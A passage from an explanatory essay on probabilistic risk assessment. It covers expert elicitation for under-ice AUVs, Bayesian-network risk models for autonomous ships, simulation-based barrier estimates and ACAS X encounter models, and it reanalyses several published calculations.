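These are the median results for some of the 14 main branches and for the whole 20-hour transit:

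| Failure | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle stuck on the underside of the ice | 24% | 27% |
| Optical fibre | 16% | 50% |
| Pilot error | 9% | 31% |
| Core control system | 2% | 29% |
| Flooded housing | 0.1% | 26% |
| Whole transit | 55% | 91% |

The two groups nearly agree about the ice but differ by a factor of almost 200 about the housings. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since engineers have built pressure housings for decades and few people have had a vehicle stuck under ice. Most of the optimists' risk comes from the ice and the fibre. Their estimates for the other 12 branches, combined through an OR gate, give a total of about 21%.

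The totals are hard to reproduce. An OR gate over all 14 branches gives 49% for the optimists and 97% for the pessimists. The published figure is higher for one group and lower for the other. Faults shared between branches could lower a total and unlisted faults could raise it, but Brito and Chang do not explain the difference.

### From 20 hours to five

No real mission had lasted 20 hours. The longest took just under 12, and several took about five, so Brito and Chang converted the estimates to a five-hour mission. They assumed a constant failure rate λ, which makes the probability of surviving for a time t

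R(t) = exp(−λt)

Five hours is a quarter of 20, so the five-hour survival probability is the fourth root of the 20-hour one:

Optimists: (1 − 0.5497)^(1/4) = 0.4503^(1/4) ≈ 0.82

Pessimists: (1 − 0.9097)^(1/4) = 0.0903^(1/4) ≈ 0.55

Over 16 such missions, the optimists' model predicts about 13 successes and the pessimists' about 9.

In their conference slides, Brito and Chang write that they expected the vehicle to suffer early-life failures. A constant failure rate is the wrong model for that because it spreads the risk evenly over the mission. The Autosub3 curve was much steeper at the start. With its exponent of 0.57, the same 20-hour estimates would give five-hour survival probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.34, or 11 and 5 expected successes in 16 missions. The forecast to be checked against the field data therefore depends partly on a formula that the experts did not choose.

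### Six successes or fifteen

Brito and Chang counted 15 missions out of the first 16, between July 2014 and October 2016, in which the crew successfully launched and recovered the vehicle. They compared this record with the two forecasts using a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The value was 20.1 for the optimists' forecast and 2.3 for the pessimists'. Brito and Chang concluded that the pessimists' model fit the record and the optimists' did not, and that operators should rely on pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

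This is a strange result. The optimists expected 13 successes, the pessimists expected 9, and there were 15.

The cause is an error in the calculation. Brito and Chang worked out the probability of getting exactly 15 successes in 16 missions when the success rate is 15/16, which is 0.38. They multiplied that by 16, got 6, and entered 6 as the observed number of successes. But 0.38 is the probability of one particular score and not a success rate, so the 6 doesn't correspond to anything that happened at sea. Putting the real count into the same test reverses the conclusion:

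| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 13 | 9 |
| Chi-square with 6 successes, as published | 20.1 | 2.3 |
| Chi-square with 15 successes | 1.6 | 9.1 |

A chi-square test is unreliable with counts this small, but the exact probabilities support the same conclusion. The chance of at least 15 successes is about 19% under the optimists' estimates and 0.1% under the pessimists'.

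### What the 16 missions tested

The one unsuccessful mission was presumably the thirteenth, which the crew aborted because of a software configuration error. Its logged duration is zero. The slides define failure as the loss of the vehicle, and by that definition all 16 missions succeeded. The optimists' estimates give only a 4% chance of 16 successes in a row, so even those estimates seem too pessimistic about losing the vehicle.

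But most of the missions were much shorter than five hours. Four were half-hour tests of launch and recovery, and another four took about two hours or less. The missions totalled 54 hours and 45 minutes, compared with 80 hours for 16 five-hour missions. At the model's constant rates, the chance of surviving the hours logged is 11% using the optimists' estimates and 0.1% using the pessimists'. If only the seven dives of five hours or more count, 46 hours in all, the figures are 16% and 0.4%. Allowing for the short trials makes the record less impressive, but it is still very unlikely under the pessimists' model.

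The difference in surroundings is a bigger problem. The experts had considered a long transit under ice, and the slides give a design range of up to 20 km from the ship. MarineLink's *Adventure Under Ice* describes the first two dives under ice, in 2014, as mainly engineering trials. *Preliminary Polar Sea Trials of Nereid-UI* reports that the four dives that year went no more than 800 m from the icebreaker Polarstern and no deeper than 45 m. WHOI's *A NUI World* recounts another cruise, probably in May 2016, when the crew ran the vehicle without its tether while testing a research ship. A good record on such dives is weak evidence about a 20-hour transit, so it can't show that the optimists were right about the mission they were asked to judge.

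The 2014 dives also show that the estimates are ambiguous. The fibre broke on three of the four dives. Scientific American's *Undersea Robot Explores Life below Arctic Ice* explains that the vehicle follows preset instructions when it loses contact, and each time the crew brought it back with acoustic signals. If "fibre failure" in the tree means a break, both groups' estimates were far too low, because their 20-hour figures convert to about 4% and 16% for a five-hour dive. If it means a break that leads to the loss of the vehicle, no such failure occurred on these dives. Brito and Chang write that the experts assessed "the likelihood of each failure occurring", which fits the first meaning better, while the slides support the second. An analyst who adds up the probabilities of breakdowns will overestimate the probability of losing the vehicle.

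A later dive came much closer to a loss. German, Jakuba and colleagues (2019) report in *Nereid Under Ice* that the vehicle "went dark" eight hours into a dive in the Arctic. It lay immobile at about 4,000 m for 72 hours before the team recovered it from beneath 90% ice cover. Someone who counts only launches and recoveries would record this dive as a success.

The vehicle was still exploring hydrothermal vents under Arctic ice in July 2023 (German, Seewald and colleagues, 2024). One video record from that expedition is numbered 044 (German, 2024, *Video along NUI profile 044 during POLARSTERN cruise PS137*), so the vehicle has probably made well over 40 dives. With records of the hours, ice conditions and near misses on each, these dives would be a much better test of the expert estimates than the first 16 missions.

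Caution may still be justified on early missions. MarineLink puts the vehicle's cost at more than $4 million, and 16 missions without a loss still leave a 95% upper bound of 17% on the chance of loss per mission. But an owner can allow for the cost by setting a low limit on acceptable risk, as the director in Southampton did for Autosub3. Choosing the pessimists' estimate because a loss would be expensive counts the expense twice. It can also stop a programme, because the pessimists' figures imply a 45% chance of loss on every five-hour mission, about twice the highest risk that director accepted for a whole campaign. Brito and Chang themselves report that the optimists' model informed the decisions to send Autosub3 to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013.

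### Averaging the answers, or discussing them

A decision-maker with two models, one giving 55% and the other 91%, has to choose one or combine them. The simplest way to combine them is to take an average, but the result depends on what the analyst averages. Brito and Chang averaged the experts' low values, medians and high values separately. Suppose one expert thinks a failure probability lies between 1% and 3%, and another thinks it lies between 21% and 23%. Averaging the limits gives 11% to 13%, a narrow range that both experts consider wrong. Averaging the full probability distributions would preserve both experts' ranges.

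*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives evidence that this matters in practice, citing a check of 33 professional studies in which the experts had also answered questions with known answers. In 18 of the studies, the ranges produced by averaging the experts' limits and medians missed the true values so often that a statistical test would reject them at the 5% level.

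Averaging expert estimates also hides misunderstandings, as it did with Autosub3. Brito and Chang recall that, for one fault in coastal water, some experts on that panel imagined the vehicle drifting safely onto a beach and others imagined it hitting rocks.

Discussion can reveal such assumptions, and Brito and colleagues had tried it before the Nereid workshop, for the Explorer, an AUV built by the Canadian firm ISE for long surveys under Arctic ice. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) describes how five experts met in Halifax in January 2010 and had some training in probability. For each of 54 faults from the vehicle's trials, they agreed on the lowest and highest plausible chance of loss. Each expert then privately gave a median and two quartiles. The facilitator plotted everyone's curves together, the experts explained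 their reasons, and the group settled on one distribution.

The group also agreed on the probability m that the planned repair for each fault would work. The remaining risk from the fault is its original chance of causing a loss multiplied by 1 − m. If a fault has a 10% chance of causing a loss and the experts are 90% sure the repair will work, the remaining chance is 1%. Accounting for repairs in this way cut the estimated risk on the longest Arctic mission, 336 km, by 24%.

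After the expedition, four of the same experts and one replacement held a second workshop to compare the forecast with what had happened. Brito and colleagues report a maximum error of 9% between the predicted and the "actual" risk. The actual risk came from updating the model with the new faults. It can't have been a measured loss rate, because the vehicle had not been lost. The panel had also assessed the new faults, so the comparison partly checked the group's judgments against each other.

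The repairs provide a more independent test. For 45 entries, Brito and Dawson list the group's confidence in the repair and whether the fault returned during 20 later missions by two identical vehicles. The experts could evidently tell which repairs were more likely to work. They had given 30 of the repairs a better than even chance, and none of those faults returned. Of the 15 they had rated at 50% or lower, five returned.

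Brito and Dawson nevertheless conclude that the experts tended to underestimate the risks and should have paid more attention to how much work went into each repair. All five faults that returned had received little or no work. Their conclusion is plausible, but five recurrences provide little data for estimating the separate effects of confidence and effort. The 32 new faults that had appeared on one of the vehicles by the second workshop are a stronger reason for concern, because agreeing about known faults did not protect the group against new ones.

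Consensus has drawbacks that these results can't measure. A group may settle on the view of its most senior or most talkative member, and once it has agreed on one curve, the owner no longer sees how far apart the experts were. The private estimates made before the discussion help with this if someone keeps them.

### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Roger Cooke's classical model lets experts disagree and can give their estimates unequal weight. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they typically give a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

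The analyst scores each expert on two properties. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing misses at least as bad as the expert's if the stated ranges were right. If an expert's 90% ranges were right, seven or more of ten true values would fall outside them about once in 110,000 tries, so an expert with that many misses scores close to zero. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but an expert whose accuracy score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight. An expert can't gain much by giving very narrow ranges, because accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores usually vary by much less.

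Experts' performance varies widely. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a good reason to test experts, but it does not show whether performance on one set of questions predicts performance on another.

Colson and Cooke repeatedly split each study's seed questions, set the weights with 80% of them and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001. Performance weights typically improved the combined score by a factor of 1.44, compared with 3.36 when the same questions were used for both weighting and testing.

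The advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small compared with the differences between experts. Someone approving a dive under ice may judge it differently, since a range that is too narrow could exclude the outcome that matters. In four of the 33 studies, equal weights did better at every size of split.

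Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the work to 40. These critics removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Cooke replies that this procedure is biased against his method, and uses a coin example to show why.

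One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails drops to 0.32. Scoring the method on the missing tail makes it look worse, by a factor of (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.01, over ten tosses. The objection is sound when there are few questions, but the larger test avoids the worst of the problem by removing several questions at a time. Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, but another team, Eggstaff and colleagues, did the main check of older studies. They tried every possible split in 62 studies and found performance weights ahead in 45.

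These tests only use seed questions to predict other seed questions, so they leave another objection unanswered. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes the dispute. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could receive more weight than an overconfident expert. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration disappears when the questions change. Rae and Alexander think expert judgments of risk deserve special trust only where the experts understand the local causes well. They find that combining several experts' judgments helps, but see no evidence that complicated processing works better than simple methods.

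The Nereid panel answered ten seed questions in 2012, the same number as in about half of the 33 studies. Brito and Chang had not used the answers by 2018 but planned to. The answers could show which of the five experts gives sensible ranges for quantities that can be looked up, but hardly who is right about the depth sensor. The optimists put its chance of failing in 20 hours at 0.05%, and the lone pessimist put it at 1%. Those estimates imply one failure in about 40,000 hours of use and one in about 2,000, respectively. The difference is large enough that pooled running hours from depth sensors on other vehicles could show which estimate is closer.

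## Autonomous ships: from a hazard workshop to a risk model on board

The risk estimates for Autosub3 and Nereid Under Ice helped people decide whether to launch. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim want an uncrewed ship to use such estimates itself, minute by minute, to choose its speed and route. The reason, according to Thomas Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), is that existing control systems are very good at optimising efficiency and cost but often can't assess safety as a crew does.

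Some ships that hold their position with thrusters already have a simple forerunner of an onboard risk model. This software calculates whether the ship would stay in place after any single failure in the thrusters or the power supply. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* that the software assumes static conditions and contains no risk model. They set out a way to build one from a hazard analysis.

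### Turning a list of hazards into a network

The paper's example is an unmanned ship that follows a planned route and changes it to avoid obstacles, while a supervisor watches from shore. The hazard is that the ship doesn't keep a safe distance from an obstacle. The analysis used STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, and began with a brainstorm of the information the guidance system needs to update the route. This produced eight items, including the type of each obstacle and its likely intentions. The paper does not list who took part, although it describes domain experts as an important source for the later steps.

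One of the four unsafe commands they found is a new route that brings an obstacle inside the safe distance. They described seven scenarios in which the guidance system might give that command. In one, the system misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and so predicts that it will manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The causes they list are poor visibility, an unreliable classification function and an obstacle that is hard to recognise.

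The Bayesian network follows the same chain. The hazard becomes the end node, and the unsafe command becomes a node that feeds into it. Each scenario becomes a factor with better and worse states. For example, the iceberg scenario becomes "obstacle classification", with the states correct, wrong and no diagnosis. Each cause becomes an input node. A cause that appears in several scenarios, such as traffic density, gets one node with several arrows.

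The analyst still has to decide where the arrows go. Utne and colleagues first connect every scenario to the unsafe command, then check whether some scenarios affect it only through others. For example, mistaking an iceberg for a ship is dangerous because it leads to a wrong prediction of where the iceberg will go. The arrow from "obstacle classification" therefore runs to "prediction of obstacle intention", and another runs from there to the unsafe command.

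This improves on drawing a network from memory, because anyone who doubts a node can trace it back to a scenario. But Utne and colleagues left the probability tables outside the scope of their paper, and they did not validate the network or test how sensitive it is to its inputs. They also covered only one unsafe command. A ship would need a network for each unsafe command, and someone would have to merge them without counting shared causes twice.

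### What a probability table does

An example with invented numbers shows how the network would handle the iceberg. Suppose the chance of a wrong classification depends only on visibility and on the condition of the classifier:

| Visibility | Classifier | Chance of a wrong classification |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Sound | 1% |
| Good | Degraded | 5% |
| Poor | Sound | 10% |
| Poor | Degraded | 40% |

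Suppose also that visibility is poor 20% of the time and the classifier is degraded 10% of the time, independently of each other. Before the ship knows anything about the conditions, the network weights each row by how often it applies:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.037

When the sensors report fog, only the last two rows apply, and the chance of a wrong classification rises from under 4% to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 13%. The ship can then slow down or give every obstacle more room.

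The network also works backwards. If the supervisor on shore notices that the ship has misclassified an obstacle, but doesn't know the visibility, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the classifier is degraded:

(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.40) / 0.0372 = 0.012 / 0.0372 ≈ 0.32

One mistake has raised the probability of a degraded classifier from 10% to 32%, which may be reason enough to take over.

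Real tables are much bigger. In the network of Utne and colleagues, "prediction of obstacle intention" has six inputs, whose states can combine in 972 ways. Arrows from two other factors, with three states each, bring the table to 8,748 rows. Their notes suggest that an obstacle's type and technical condition could act through its manoeuvrability alone, but that would still leave 486 rows. A panel of experts could not carefully fill in thousands of rows one at a time, and no fleet of autonomous ships has sailed long enough to fill them from records.

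### From a risk estimate to a decision

*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) connects a network of this kind to the ship's controls. The controller selects the machinery to run, the control mode and the target speed, and updates these choices as conditions change along the route. It balances risk against operating cost. A lower speed, for example, gives the ship more time to detect an obstacle but delays the voyage. Somebody has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and Utne and colleagues had called defining such a trade-off a major challenge.

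The next version, which Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) describe in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, also uses electronic navigational charts to give the risk model accurate information about the ship's surroundings. They added a systematic check of the controller against safety and performance requirements. The check uses temporal logic, a notation for describing behaviour over time, to express rules such as "the ship never comes within 50 metres of the shore". A simulated voyage shows how close the ship came to breaking the rule. Gaussian processes, a statistical method, use the simulated results to estimate that margin for voyages nobody has simulated.

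Johansen and colleagues also compared the controller with a conventional crewed ship, using data from two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This is reassuring about everyday sailing, but two routes provide little evidence about rare events. Controllers with quite different probability tables could have sailed both routes in much the same way. The formal check is also limited because it can find only violations of written requirements.

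### Planning a route through a harbour

In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put the network inside a route planner. The planner picks random points in navigable water and connects them into a tree of possible routes. At intervals along each branch, it queries the network with the ship's position, heading and time of passage. The network returns probabilities for five levels of severity, separately for collision and grounding.

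For this, Gezer and colleagues started from two earlier networks and added severity nodes. They also made the inputs describe the move under consideration instead of the ship's present situation, because a planner has to compare places the ship has not yet reached.

To compare routes, the planner reduces the probabilities to a single score. The five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, have the weights 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The score for one hazard is the average weight divided by the maximum:

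r = (4p₂ + 16p₃ + 64p₄ + 256p₅) / 256

where p₂ to p₅ are the probabilities of the four levels above negligible. The planner then combines the two hazards as if they were independent:

r(total) = 1 − (1 − r(collision)) × (1 − r(grounding))

It rejects any branch on which the total exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point. Among the remaining routes, it searches for one that is short, low in accumulated risk and free of sharp turns.

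Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence applies here. A 1% chance of a catastrophe, such as a death or the loss of the ship, gets the same score (0.01) as a 16% chance of moderate damage, such as a bent propeller. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out the spread of outcomes. However, the planner stores the full probabilities at every point it explores, so an operator can look up which hazard gave a stretch of water a bad score.

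The limit of 0.15 allows more risk than it appears to. Moderate damage has a weight of 16, so a route on which moderate damage from grounding was certain would score 0.06. Adding a certain collision of the same severity would bring the total to 0.12, which is still acceptable. The planner would normally avoid such a route, because at a score of 0.06 it counts each metre as about 57 metres without risk. But a hard limit matters most when every available route is bad, and in that case a limit of 0.15 could let the ship proceed into near-certain damage.

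The limit is a design parameter and is not tied to the standards that regulators use for ships. Utne and colleagues cite a proposal by the International Maritime Organization that would limit the yearly chance of death on new ships to 1 in 10,000 for crew members and 1 in 100,000 for passengers and third parties. A ship cannot use either figure to decide whether the next 50 metres are acceptable. The organisation issued a safety code for autonomous ships in 2026, and operators still have to verify that a given operation is safe enough.

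Choices like the severity weights also affect where a ship goes. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) tested several risk measures in simulations and on an autonomous vessel in the Trondheimsfjord, and found that the choice of measure influenced the planned path.

Gezer and colleagues tested their planner in a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund, a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. The ship needed a new plan about every 17 seconds. One risk calculation took 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner had time for about 88,000 calculations per plan, enough for a tree of roughly 1,640 points. A more detailed network would take longer per calculation, so the planner could explore fewer routes.

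The planner does not account for the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low, which any ship's officer would object to. Gezer and colleagues suggest building the rules into the network, because a manoeuvre that other crews don't expect is dangerous even at a comfortable distance.

### The dispute over data

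STPA and Bayesian networks have become the most common risk assessment tools in the design of autonomous ships, according to *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*. One reason given in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) is that neither needs a large set of historical safety data.

The argument is sound for STPA, because analysts can list icebergs as a hazard before an autonomous ship has hit one. It is only partly true for Bayesian networks. Analysts can still run the calculation without records, since the probabilities can come from any source. But those probabilities then come from someone's judgment, and the output looks the same as if they had come from a thousand voyages.

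Gezer and colleagues supplied the judgment themselves. They used ranked nodes, a technique that generates a probability table from one weight for each input and a variance. A factor with eight inputs needs nine numbers instead of thousands of rows. This makes large networks practical, but nobody has considered most of the rows individually. If fog and heavy traffic together are much worse than the weights imply, the table will be wrong for those conditions.

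They did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they write that its values are useful for comparing one place with another but are not accident frequencies. Their definition of risk includes the background knowledge behind the probabilities, which covers the structure of the network and the judgments in its tables. They acknowledge that the network does not express the uncertainty in this knowledge. The variance in a ranked node describes how loosely an input influences the result, not how unsure the analysts were about the weight.

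In the fog example, suppose the expert who gave a working classifier a 10% error rate in poor visibility would have accepted anything from 3% to 30%. The 13% chance of a wrong classification could then be as low as 7% or as high as 31%. A ship that slows down above 15% should carry on at 7% and slow down at 31%, but the network shows only 13%, so the ship carries on in both cases. The panels for the underwater vehicles at least gave the owner an optimistic and a pessimistic figure.

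Gezer and colleagues propose the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. This would probably improve the weights, but some uncertainty would remain. To take that uncertainty into account, the ship would also need a network that carries a range of values through to the decision, for instance by repeating the calculation with several plausible sets of weights. The ship already has to fit 88,000 calculations into 17 seconds, so even ten sets would add a lot of computation.

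### A cooling system with borrowed failure rates

A group based mainly at Aalto University in Finland filled its tables from records instead. *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships* (Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2022) studied the seawater cooling system of a ship whose machinery runs without people on board. If seawater stops flowing, the engines overheat and the ship can lose all power. A project engineer from Helsinki Shipyard and two marine engineers joined the researchers in brainstorming sessions.

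They found seven unsafe commands and nine causal scenarios, and looked up failure rates for conventional equipment. Like Brito and Chang, they assumed a constant rate λ, so the chance of a failure within a year of 8,760 hours is 1 − exp(−8,760λ):

| Failure | Rate per hour | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Water pump | 0.0000302 | 23% |
| Controller hardware | 0.000015 | 12% |
| Software function | 0.00001 | 8.4% |
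| Valve | 0.0000018 | 1.6% |
| Pressure sensor | 0.00000063 | 0.6% |
| Communication line | 0.000000025 | 0.02% |

The network links scenarios, unsafe commands and the hazard with OR gates, so any one failure is enough to reduce the flow of seawater below the safe limit. The network gives this hazard a 32.8% chance per year before a decision is made on which of the proposed safety measures to install.

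One of the unsafe commands is an omission: the controller doesn't open the valves to the standby cooler when the main one clogs. Its probability is 12.8%. Suppose the flow has in fact dropped. Under an OR gate this omission always causes the hazard, so the probability that it has happened is

P(omission | low flow) = 1 × 0.1278 / 0.3280 ≈ 0.39

The same calculation gives 43% for a failed pump. The probabilities of all the causes add up to more than 100%, because several can happen in the same year.

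The network then helped rank the safety measures. Alarms, software testing before and during service, and a second control module for the crew on shore together cut the chance of the hazard from 33% to 18%. Another set of measures cut it only to 31%. The engineers in the sessions had suggested the second control module as a backup in case the main controller makes an error, so the analysis led to a change in the design.

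With better numbers, the ranking may stay the same, but the 33% will probably change. The ship has three pumps, and a standby pump that fails to start matters only if the one in service has also failed. An OR gate leaves out this condition. If two pumps each have an independent 23% chance of failing within the year, the chance that both fail is about 5%, and lower still if someone repairs the first. Chaal and colleagues note that their probabilities are higher than those from traditional methods. They link this to the interactions between sensors and software that STPA identified, but the OR gates are a simpler explanation.

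The top of the network also still relies on judgment. The published results imply that low flow has an 80% probability of leading to minor damage, a 60% probability of leading to a loss of cooling and a 40% probability of leading to severe damage. These figures are so round that they look more like estimates than values taken from records.

### Do statistics from crewed ships transfer?

Chaal and colleagues argue that the borrowed failure rates are realistic because a future ship will probably have much the same cooling system with different controls. This is reasonable for the metal parts, but a pump's failure rate also depends on how people look after it. Crews currently have to inspect the cooling system every day. Without them, a leaking seal that an engineer would have tightened in the morning may leak until the ship reaches port.

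The pump rate also comes from OREDA, a database to which oil and gas companies contribute, so the analysts applied it to a different industry as well as to a ship without a crew.

Failure rates are harder to justify for software. A rate of one error per 100,000 hours describes some earlier program, while a new controller may have a flaw that appears every time a certain valve sticks, or may not have that flaw. Leveson and Thomas object to failure probabilities for this reason, and their objection is especially relevant here because software errors account for three of the nine scenarios. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) addresses part of the problem by first examining how each piece of software could fail and then building the network. This produces a better list of failures but does not provide a better basis for estimating their rates.

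Gezer and colleagues cite European figures for 2015 to 2024, in which 54.2% of the marine casualties and incidents that authorities investigated involved at least one human action. These records leave out the accidents that crews prevented, for example by noticing a strange noise or distrusting a radar echo, and people on shore will make mistakes too, so ships without crews won't necessarily have half as many accidents. Utne and colleagues cite work by Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, who expected fewer navigational accidents on ships without crews but possibly worse consequences from fires and structural failures, since nobody on board could contain the damage.

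Records of weather, water depth and the density of other traffic should transfer well, because these don't depend on whether a ship has a crew. Equipment failure rates can serve as a starting point if someone who maintains the equipment adjusts them. Rates of human error and successful recovery, which strongly influence older models of collision risk, mostly don't transfer. Utne and colleagues took many of the states in their network from studies of crewed ships, but they warn that the usual categories of human error don't apply directly to autonomous ships. They also cite a review of 64 existing models of ship collisions and groundings that found none directly suitable.

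### Probabilities from a simulator

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) at Vanderbilt University tried to depend less on experts. In *ReSonAte*, they used bow-tie diagrams to estimate the risk of a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator, and did a preliminary test of the method on an underwater vehicle. Bow-tie diagrams show threats on the left, consequences on the right, and between them the barriers that should stop the threats from leading to the consequences.

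One barrier was the driving software's ability to slow down for a vehicle ahead. To measure it, they ran 300 simulated scenes. Each contained exactly one such threat, while the weather, the camera faults and other conditions varied. If the barrier failed in k out of n scenes with a given condition, they estimated the probability of failure as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same answer as the Bayesian calculation for the underwater vehicle with 20 safe missions if the prior is Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

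Over 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with the collisions that followed. The networks for ships have no comparable test. But the probabilities and the collisions came from the same simulator, so the result shows that the method works on simulated roads, not that it works on real ones. Hartsell and colleagues also relied on judgment. They chose the threats, assumed that barriers fail independently, and applied the probabilities they had measured for vehicles to pedestrians, because the software seemed about equally good at detecting both.

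Rare failures are the main obstacle. A barrier that fails once in 100,000 encounters will almost certainly not fail in 300 scenes, and Laplace's rule will then put its failure rate at 1/302, about 330 times too high. Hartsell and colleagues note that accidents were fairly common in their prototypes and would be much rarer in a finished product. They suggest steering future simulations towards dangerous combinations of conditions. This would produce more failures, but the analyst must then correct for oversampling those conditions.

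A ship simulator could be used in the same way to estimate how often a classifier mistakes an iceberg for a ship in fog. Those estimates would replace some of the weights that Gezer and colleagues chose themselves, if simulated fog affects the cameras as real fog does.

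## Aircraft collision avoidance: a safety model built from recorded radar tracks

Gezer and colleagues had to choose the weights in their ship's network themselves. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have far better records, because radar tracks most air traffic. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used such records to develop the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision.

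Its predecessor is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulators worldwide require on large passenger and cargo aircraft. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and projects their flight paths and its own aircraft's path in straight lines. If another aircraft's projected path comes too close to its own, TCAS tells the pilots to climb, descend or keep their vertical speed within limits. "Alert" here means such an instruction.

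TCAS has prevented many collisions, but it relies on many hand-written rules about what aircraft and pilots will do. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to descend, and they did. It told the other crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the first crew to climb instead, but its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later fixed this case, but changing the rules is slow. Version 7.1, a small revision, took nearly six years to develop and validate.

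TCAS also alerts pilots who are in no danger. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013) that more than 80% of its alerts in the United States come during normal operations. About half come from a single legal situation, in which an aircraft flying by visual rules passes 500 feet above or below one flying on instruments. Cutting the alerts without adding collisions is hard. Mike Castle, who worked on ACAS X, told the Flight Safety Foundation that a system could be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots all the time.

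### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

Testing such a system requires many near collisions, but real ones are very rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. The laboratory had recordings of 24 million flight hours, in which the expected number of collisions at that rate is about 0.24. So the laboratory built an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other, and used it to generate as many encounters as the tests needed.

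Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, used data collected from more than 120 American radars between December 2007 and August 2008. A coarse search found 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that had come close. Stricter tests of distance and data quality reduced these to 943,386, and removing pairs in which both aircraft were flying by visual rules left 599,794. The team then removed 125,003 cases of formation flying, 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace and 10,940 parallel runway operations, since many of these aircraft were close on purpose. That left 411,867 encounters.

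They described each encounter with 16 quantities, including the speeds, turn rates and climb rates of both aircraft, their altitude, the angle between their paths and the distance by which they missed. They sorted each quantity into bins and counted how often each combination occurred. The counts fill the tables of a Bayesian network. For example, the lowest altitude layer had 197,960 encounters, of which 22,504 were in class B airspace, the kind around the busiest airports. There are four airspace categories, and the team added one to each count:

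P(class B | lowest layer) = (22,504 + 1) / (197,960 + 4) ≈ 0.114

This is Laplace's rule again, extended from two outcomes to four. Adding one to each count barely changes the probabilities here, but it keeps an event that the radars never recorded from having a probability of zero. The radars recorded 28,204 encounters between 10,000 and 18,000 feet, none of them in class D airspace, and the rule gives an encounter at those altitudes a 1 in 28,208 probability of being in class D.

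A second network gives the probability of each turn rate and climb rate in the next second, given the current ones. To generate an encounter, the computer samples a situation at the closest point of approach and the movements of both aircraft, then positions the aircraft so that they will reach that situation if nobody intervenes. It then simulates the encounter with and without a collision avoidance system. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

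The probabilities come from counting the data, and an algorithm chose most of the arrows in the networks by scoring possible structures against it. People set the bins and some limits on the arrows. Kochenderfer and colleagues also show that the probabilities had almost stopped changing by the time they had added all the data. Nine months of data were therefore enough to describe traffic during that period, though not necessarily at other times. Coverage is uneven, however, with 90% of the encounters below 10,000 feet and only 1.4% above 29,000 feet, where airliners cruise.

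### How a cost becomes advice

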